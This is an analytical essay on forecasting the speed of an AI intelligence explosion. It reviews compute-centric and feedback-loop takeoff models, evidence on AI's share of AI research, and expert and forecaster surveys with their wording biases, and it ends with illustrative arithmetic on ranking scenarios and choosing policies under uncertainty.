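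Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that look for good ideas among many useless ones and must test each idea they choose. An agent's intelligence, β (a different quantity from Chan's β), is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *p* of the ideas are good, its chance of testing a good one is

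β + (1 − β) × *p*

If half the ideas are good, a more intelligent agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 1.7 times as often as one with a β of 0.1. If one idea in a hundred is good, it succeeds 8.3 times as often. The ratio cannot exceed 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), however hard the search is.

The absolute time may matter more than the ratio. If a new technology needs fifty sequential discoveries and each test takes a month, the more intelligent agent still takes about four and a half years. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field and 9.4 in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took a hundred times as long.

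Much of this limit follows from how Luuk built the simulation, in which intelligence affects only which idea an agent tests next. A real superintelligence might also invent quicker tests, run many at once, or learn more from each result. The simulation is therefore better evidence that physical work slows progress than of how large the slowdown would be. Physical work also does little to limit AI research itself, which is almost entirely digital, as Luuk accepts.

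### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's report, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, combines several of these frictions in one simulation. He uses it to estimate how long AI would take to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. Improvements in software count as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The length of the transition then depends on how much more effective compute developers need to train AI at 100 per cent than at 20 per cent, and how quickly they can get it. Davidson's best guess is that they need 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. His estimate of the time changes as he adds more factors to the calculation.

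| Version of the model | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human research and spending only | About 8 years |
| The same with more careful treatment of bottlenecks | About 12 years |
| With AI also contributing to research and the economy | About 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | About 3 years |

AI's own contribution cuts the estimate by more than half. The estimate finally falls from five years to three for two reasons. If AGI turns out to be easy to train, the gap can't be very large, so the average gap across the runs is smaller than the best guess. In some runs, AI also automates research earlier than the rest of the economy, as Davidson expects. Across all the runs, 10 per cent of takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and 10 per cent lasted more than 12.5 years.

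The simulation has chips as one of its main inputs, and its progress slows both because research has falling returns and because there are tasks AI can't yet do. The simulation leaves out training data and the delay between developing a system and using it. It also assumes that capability rises continuously with research, so it can't produce most kinds of sudden jump. Davidson informally adjusted his final probabilities to allow for some of these omissions.

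The length of a takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap. In his rough calculation, progress is half an order of magnitude (about threefold) per year, so a tenfold gap takes two years to cross and a gap of a factor of 100 million takes sixteen. Most of the shortest takeoffs either combine a small gap with a leading developer that can still acquire a much larger share of the world's chips, or start after AI has already automated much of AI research. In the first case, the speed comes mainly from spending and depends little on *r*.

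### Three feedback loops

The central model covers only software. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) describes three loops, which differ in how long they take and how much AI would speed them up at first.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training methods and data | About 3 months to train a new model, less to refine one | 2 to 20 times |
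| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the methods for making them | Many months to bring a design into production | Perhaps 2 to 14 times |
| Chip production | Builds factories and chips, with robots | Years to build a factory | Probably the smallest |

Forethought calls the note rough and the software figures very speculative. The chip estimates come from interviews with people in the field. Interviewees thought a narrow AI designer working a hundred times faster than a person might double or quadruple the pace of hardware progress over a year, and a perfect chip design might speed it up 4 to 14 times over two years.

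AI is likely to automate software research first because the tasks are similar to one another, wholly digital and well recorded, whereas chip factories involve physical work on which AI has much less data. The slower hardware loops could still start suddenly if the software loop had by then produced AI capable enough to automate hardware work all at once and shorten some of its delays. A software explosion that stalls for lack of new ideas might therefore resume once hardware improves.

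Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite output, within six years. That is impossible, so the result is best read as a sign that the combined loops are strong. It also suggests that estimates based on software alone may be too low when other kinds of research are partly automated.

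### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, models AI progress from today's systems to superintelligence. In this model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running), and then the intelligence explosion begins. The first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather do without its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

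The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from the group becoming less confident that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the coding. Small early gains bring full automation closer and lead to further gains, so a modest change in the early speed-up can move the date by years.

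The group has since returned to its earlier forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Because the forecast moved by several years and then returned within about a year, readers should be wary of any single date from a model like this, including the latest one.

### How much research AI already does

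*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see the present situation as the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to modern programming languages or spreadsheets. Both groups can cite figures from AI companies.

AI companies use AI far more than they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Chan and colleagues, reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median researcher's daily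 spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. A researcher could spend $600 a day on agents and throw away most of what they produce, and writing code is only part of research. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Technical workers whom METR surveyed put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a study published in July 2025, Becker and colleagues found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

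There is some evidence that AI is getting better at judgement as well as coding. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. Separately, an automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

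However, GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took them about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, according to The Decoder. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to work on the same problem, but they made only small contributions.

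Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a possible explanation. They compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low ones. People who watch its first hour will be impressed, but they will learn little about the apples at the top of the tree. The NanoGPT agents started from code that people had already improved many times, so few easy improvements were left.

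Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about its usual rate this year, which is hard to reconcile with research going four times faster overall. But AI could still be contributing. If ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress requires more and more effort, and AI may be supplying part of the increase. The index also doesn't cover unreleased models.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

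Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term recursive self-improvement because people define it in so many ways. They ask instead when AI progress could keep accelerating without any more human researchers or training chips. In their model this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software growth

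The return to research is about 1, as above. The third quantity is about 6.5, because software that is 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the capability index. So the threshold for the middle quantity is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To meet it, an AI that scores one point higher than its predecessor has to increase the company's research effort by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point corresponded to a rise of about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop would then be a little under 0.6, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity.

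However, the calculation averages over the whole period, and the effect seems to be growing. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came from the most recent eight points, each point added about 19 per cent, and the loop is already past the threshold. The return to research matters just as much. The higher value of 2.1 lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, which the average has already passed, while the lower value of 0.8 raises it to about 18 per cent.

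In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose". They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration and don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. Chan and colleagues, drawing on the same work, conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Both judgements seem fair. The data make it unlikely that an explosion is already under way, but they give little reason for confidence about 2027 or 2028.

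AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast software efficiency is improving at these companies, how their research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The companies could publish much of this without revealing how their models work.

### Which assumption matters most

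The starting pace scales the whole timetable. If the first doubling takes three months instead of six, every time in the first table is halved, but the rows marked "never" don't change. The strength of the loop matters more, because when it is near 1, a small change can determine whether progress fades or explodes. That strength depends on *r*, on how far chips limit experiments, and on how much research a better AI can do. The last has the least evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost none that fits their model.

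An estimate from any of these models is a conditional probability. The 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate begin only once AI has fully automated the research, and apply only if *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. To get an overall probability, an analyst has to estimate the probability of each condition given the ones before it. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it |
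|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research by 2030 | 60% |
| The loop is then stronger than 1 | 50% |
| It stays above 1 until progress is ten times faster | 80% |
| Governments and companies don't stop it | 75% |

Multiplying these figures gives 18 per cent. The result would be 7 per cent if the second figure were 20 per cent, and 29 per cent if it were 80 per cent. The last row is included because the models leave out politics. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the companies themselves paused some training over the summer.

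The model's structure may be wrong too. Davidson varied the inputs to his simulation, so his range covers uncertainty about their values but not about whether effective compute is the right way to think about progress. Someone who gives a model two-thirds weight, gets 18 per cent from it and would otherwise say 10 per cent should report about 15 per cent. Writing down the weight and both estimates lets others see whether they disagree about the measurements or about the model.

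A strong loop would make two of the five running cases more likely, the one in which AI automates research within months and the one with continuous but fast growth. These models can't distinguish between the two because they treat software as a single quantity and don't represent the gap between one company and its rivals.

The effect on slow diffusion is less direct. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills, such as improving algorithms and solving mathematical problems, than in the broad skills that most of the economy needs. That would combine the rapid progress inside AI labs that *AI 2027* describes with the slow economic change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a future that none of the five cases describes well.

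## Estimating likelihood from expert judgement and forecasting panels

An analyst who models an intelligence explosion must still estimate some numbers that nobody can measure, such as the chance that governments step in. The usual way to get them is to ask people who might know. Researchers have asked published AI scientists, standing panels of experts and users of forecasting websites. A few full-time forecasters also publish their own estimates.

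### Who answers which question

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

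AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about one person in ten, and analysed 1,580 responses.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Over 60 years later |
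| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts also asks respondents about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in that time. Thirty years is long enough for a takeoff of eighteen months or one of twenty-five years, so these two probabilities hardly help to choose between the running cases.

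In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers expected AI first to speed up programming, then to handle parts of a research project alone, and finally to run whole research cycles. Some disliked the term "intelligence explosion" but still discussed one as the natural consequence. Participants disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would be. Many expected the leading laboratories to keep their most capable models for internal use, which would hide much of a capability takeoff from outsiders.

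The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its monthly surveys track the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compare them with the public's. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions. AI meets the panel's definition of AGI only if it outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

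Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and earn a score for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. The questions use narrower tests than most definitions of AGI so that a referee can check whether the event has happened. This probably makes the dates earlier.

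The AI Futures Project relies on a few of its own staff, who combine its model with their personal judgement. Their date for the automation of coding can't be compared directly with the panel's date for AGI.

### How wording moves the answers

Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey expect machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years after they can do every task. This is strange, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in all three earlier surveys and could not explain them. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, though they were told not to. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) included an instruction to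 assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a stated year, and the other half gave the year in which the milestone would reach a stated probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the result depends on judgement calls about how to fit curves to the answers and combine them.

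A writer could accurately report that researchers' fears of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024, or that they barely changed, depending on which average the writer quotes. The median answer rose from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent in 2023, and Portfolio gives it as 18.3 per cent in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked them to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one fitted best. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. An expert could give that figure because she sees a 23 per cent chance of a world so changed that everybody chooses "rapid", or because she is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The institute first reported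 the figure as a plain probability, but corrected this after criticism, as a reader explains in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

Surveys also define HLMI differently, and even specialists can confuse the definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median estimate of an even chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the latest AI Impacts result, but HLMI in the 2016 survey only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues deliberately chose the stricter test that AI Impacts still uses. At one point, Sarma and colleagues attach the easier definition to the stricter survey's results.

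The term AGI is no clearer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and 52 per cent thought reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. When researchers disagree this much about whether AGI already exists, an average of their forecast dates would mean very little.

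### Splitting a vague question

"Will takeoff be fast?" combines several questions, and two people may answer different ones. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project represents the debate as a network in which each disputed claim affects others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses four questions:

- Will AI progress feed on itself until it becomes explosive?
- Will capability jump around human level even without that feedback?
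- How fast will the economy grow afterwards?
- Will many projects have the most powerful systems, or only a few?

Hanson and a general sceptic about AI give the same answers, on the project's reading, to every question except the one about growth. Hanson expects the economy to double in weeks or months, while the sceptic expects doubling to take years or longer.

The network then breaks each question down further. For example, a jump is more likely if only a few breakthroughs remain, because the last one makes up a larger share of the progress still needed.

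The answers also affect one another. If capability jumps, one project will presumably reach the new level first. Suppose an analyst gives a jump a 20 per cent chance and a single dominant project a 30 per cent chance overall. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent chance of both. But if a jump would raise the chance of dominance to 80 per cent, the chance of both is 16 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement over dates and speed into three disputes, each with its own evidence.

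| Dispute | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can larger versions of today's systems reach AGI, or does it need new methods? | Whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems |
| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI change the economy? | How deeply organisations rebuild their work around AI |
| Takeoff | How fast will capability rise after human level? | The share of AI research that AI does, and whether progress speeds up as a result |

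This prevents some false disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. It also clarifies which question new evidence bears on. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but researchers found minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024. Both facts are evidence about diffusion, not much about takeoff. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the dispute over diffusion will be the hardest to settle gradually, because slow effects today are compatible with both slow and eventually rapid change.

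Some disagreements might come from values, in which case more evidence would not settle them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which includes many interviews about AI. They used language models to extract each guest's reasoning, compare opposing arguments and find the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values.

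One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will rise gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements depend on this one. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

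Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the percentages depend on how the language models sorted the arguments. Some disputes also depend on values, as Hanson's argument with Carlsmith shows. But the result suggests that many people who disagree about AI risk could at least agree on what evidence to look for.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A minister can't tell from a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of disaster whether a particular law would lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 30. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions about how the forecast would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements.

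*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, applies this idea to 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers asked 272 experts to judge each risk first assuming that current trends continue, then assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, under current trends. With efforts to reduce the risks, the number fell to five.

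The comparison gives a government a reason to act, which the first figure alone would not. But it doesn't show which efforts would help most, and it reflects the experts' beliefs about those efforts rather than evidence that they work. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition is a sign of danger. Suppose AI has an even chance of being hard to control. A treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case, but governments are much more likely to sign one if they see that the danger is serious.

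| | Chance of a treaty | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| AI is easy to control | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Across both possibilities, the chance of catastrophe is 16 per cent given a treaty and 11 per cent given no treaty. Someone who compared only these two forecasts would conclude that the treaty was harmful. It is better to compare the chances of catastrophe with and without the treaty under the same circumstances, for example if AI proves hard to control in 2029.

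### Vivid scenarios

Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely too.

Extra detail can make a scenario seem more likely by giving events a cause. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, so the second group gave a higher probability, even though the first outcome includes every case of the second.

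*AI 2027* contains dozens of specific events, so the chance that all of them happen as written is close to zero. But the case in which AI automates research within months needs only a few of them. It could happen at a different company, without a Chinese rival close behind or in a different year. If thirty mutually exclusive storylines lead to this case and each has a 1 per cent chance, the case has a 30 per cent chance. Analysts should therefore estimate probabilities for cases, not for the stories that illustrate them.

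Multiplying can also make a conclusion look too unlikely. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, powerful systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable systems with goals that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent.

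However, the failures may have common causes. A race between countries could both prevent a ban and leave too little time for safety research. If the first protection has a 50 per cent chance of failing, but each of the three later ones has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction rises to about 26 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of each way of surviving on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, which is the right method. This is hard to do because people have to imagine a world in which several of their expectations have already proved wrong.

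A detailed scenario is still useful for discovering consequences. A government that works through the events month by month may find that nobody has the authority to inspect a laboratory, and that gap is worth fixing even if the scenario has a 2 per cent chance of happening. Other people can also check the scenario's specific predictions.

### How the forecasts have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario were advancing at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the 33 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to 51, ending in mid-2029. But this assumes that the ratio stays constant, whereas most of the acceleration in the scenario comes after 2025. The AI Futures Project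 was also grading its own forecasts, and its overall figure depends on how it combined very different measures.

By then, the group's model had moved its forecast for the automation of coding several years later, but the forecast subsequently returned to 2027. Part of the new evidence concerned the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Sarma and colleagues cite about seven months between 2019 and 2025, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put it at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

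Larger groups of experts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Mathematics may be the clearest example. In 2023, AI researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years for long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent.

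OpenAI has since claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model and had warned that results without machine-checked proofs might contain errors. Even if mathematicians reject part of this work, the 2023 estimates look much too long.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 10 per cent chance of automating every occupation moved later, although the date for a 50 per cent chance moved earlier.

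Older predictions give another reason for caution. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency for forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though the evidence for this is limited. The latest AI Impacts date fits the pattern, since it was 18 years away at the time of the survey. But the 2016 date was 45 years away, so the predicted wait has shortened over the series instead of staying constant.

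### What a good short-range record is worth

Accurate predictions of 2025 benchmark scores are some reason to trust a forecaster, but they may not be evidence for that person's view of the transition. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI software to double in efficiency every six months for the next year. One thinks AI will then speed up its own research, while the other expects a shortage of chips to hold research back. Their forecasts for the first year will get the same score, so we can't use that score to choose between their views on takeoff.

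Forecasters can also do well on short-range questions by extending existing trends, and they get regular feedback. The transition may depend on whether those trends break, and it will happen at most once. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions about AI risk. A poor short-range record is somewhat more informative than a good one, because a person who repeatedly underestimates what AI will be able to do in the coming year has probably misunderstood something that also matters for later years.

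### Who gets to answer

The choice of experts can affect a survey's results as much as the question does. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it is achievable.

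The audience at an event can be even less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, they gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, about three times the average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who come to hear about a danger are probably more worried about it than people who don't.

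Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its survey sample, so their researchers are probably under-represented. Those researchers know the most about unreleased models and about how much research AI already does. Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted also didn't reply, and nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers as those who did.

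Yet the people with the best information often have money at stake. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a forecast can attract investors and staff and persuade officials that the company's work is important. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending most on AI also tend to make the boldest claims about its arrival, so their spending does not independently confirm those claims. A company might spend heavily even if it had doubts, for fear that a rival would develop advanced AI first.

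Forecasters with a stake in the answer can still be right, and employees who warn about their own company's product may be speaking against their financial interest. Critics of AI can also have reputations, funding or jobs that depend on their views. Analysts should report the answers of company staff, academic researchers and independent forecasters separately.

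## Ranking the scenarios and revising the ranking

Once an analyst has assigned probabilities to the scenarios, they can rank them by how likely they are, how much they would preserve, or how much preparation they deserve. People often confuse these rankings, for example by giving most of a budget to the most likely scenario without asking how much harm it would do.

### One example, three orders

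Suppose that only four futures are possible. The example omits brain emulation to keep the arithmetic short, and "sudden" means the scenario in which AI automates research within months. Preservation is a single score from 0 to 1 that combines the six parts, from physical safety to the ability to correct mistakes, and the loss is 1 minus that score. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Preservation | Loss | Probability × loss |
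|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Continuous but fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Slow diffusion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately slowed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Fast continuous growth is the most likely scenario. The deliberately slowed transition preserves the most but is the least likely of the four. The last column shows how much each scenario adds to the total expected loss of 0.39. Fast continuous growth also adds the most to that loss, at 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the sudden case.

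That lead depends heavily on how much the sudden case is assumed to preserve. If it preserved only 0.1, its loss would be 0.9, and it would rank first with 0.18. The two cases tie when the sudden one preserves 0.2. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which scenario poses the greatest danger, because one expects courts and elections to survive a sudden takeoff in damaged form and the other expects to lose them.

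Even the last column isn't quite a list of priorities, because priorities also depend on how much of each loss spending can prevent. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One would prevent a tenth of the loss under continuous growth, reducing the expected loss by 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016. The other would prevent half of the loss in the sudden case, reducing the expected loss by 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. The government should pay for the second programme, although continuous growth has the larger expected loss.

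Sarma and colleagues give similar advice without the arithmetic. They tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, particularly those that nobody has adequately prepared for. In their experience, planning for a hard case often produces tools that also work in easier ones. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, also recommends that governments address the most challenging scenarios first. Planners still need some minimum standard of plausibility, because otherwise a scenario could get funding just for being frightening.

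### Rules for choosing a policy

Suppose a government must choose among three policies: carrying on as now, paying for inspectors and backup systems, or giving officials emergency powers to stop any AI project. The emergency powers help most in the sudden scenario, but in the others they do more harm to institutions than good. The table shows how much each policy would preserve in each scenario, assuming for now that the policy doesn't change the scenarios' probabilities.

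| Policy | Sudden | Continuous | Slow diffusion | Slowed | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prepare | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Emergency powers | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a decision maker should first remove *dominated* actions, those for which another action does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A policy that scored 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 would be dominated by carrying on. Nearly everyone accepts this step, but there is no single best way to choose among the actions that remain, because different ones are best in different states. Here, a different policy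 is best in each of the last three columns.

**Expected value** multiplies each score by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. Carrying on wins by 0.005, but preparing would win if five percentage points of probability moved from slow diffusion to the sudden case. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within five points. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and an exact probability for each scenario is a very strong assumption.

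A 1 per cent chance of losing everything also has the same expected value as a certain loss of 1 per cent of the total value. People who think extinction is worse than a hundred losses of that size have to reflect that in the scores or use a rule other than expected value.

**A minimum threshold** excludes any policy that could lead to an unacceptable result. With a threshold of 0.5, the government can't carry on as now, and preparing has the higher expected value of the two remaining policies. With a threshold of 0.55, only the emergency powers pass, and with 0.6, no policy does. The outcome therefore depends on the threshold chosen, and a poor result in one very unlikely scenario can exclude a policy that works well in all the others.

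A stricter version, *maximin*, picks the policy whose worst score is best, which here means the emergency powers. It can make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well off people are under the present policy but knows only how many of them would be better off under a new one. The new policy could always turn out worse on average, so a maximin planner keeps the present policy whatever the evidence. With AI, the same rule can favour drastic change, because keeping the present policy may have the worst possible result.

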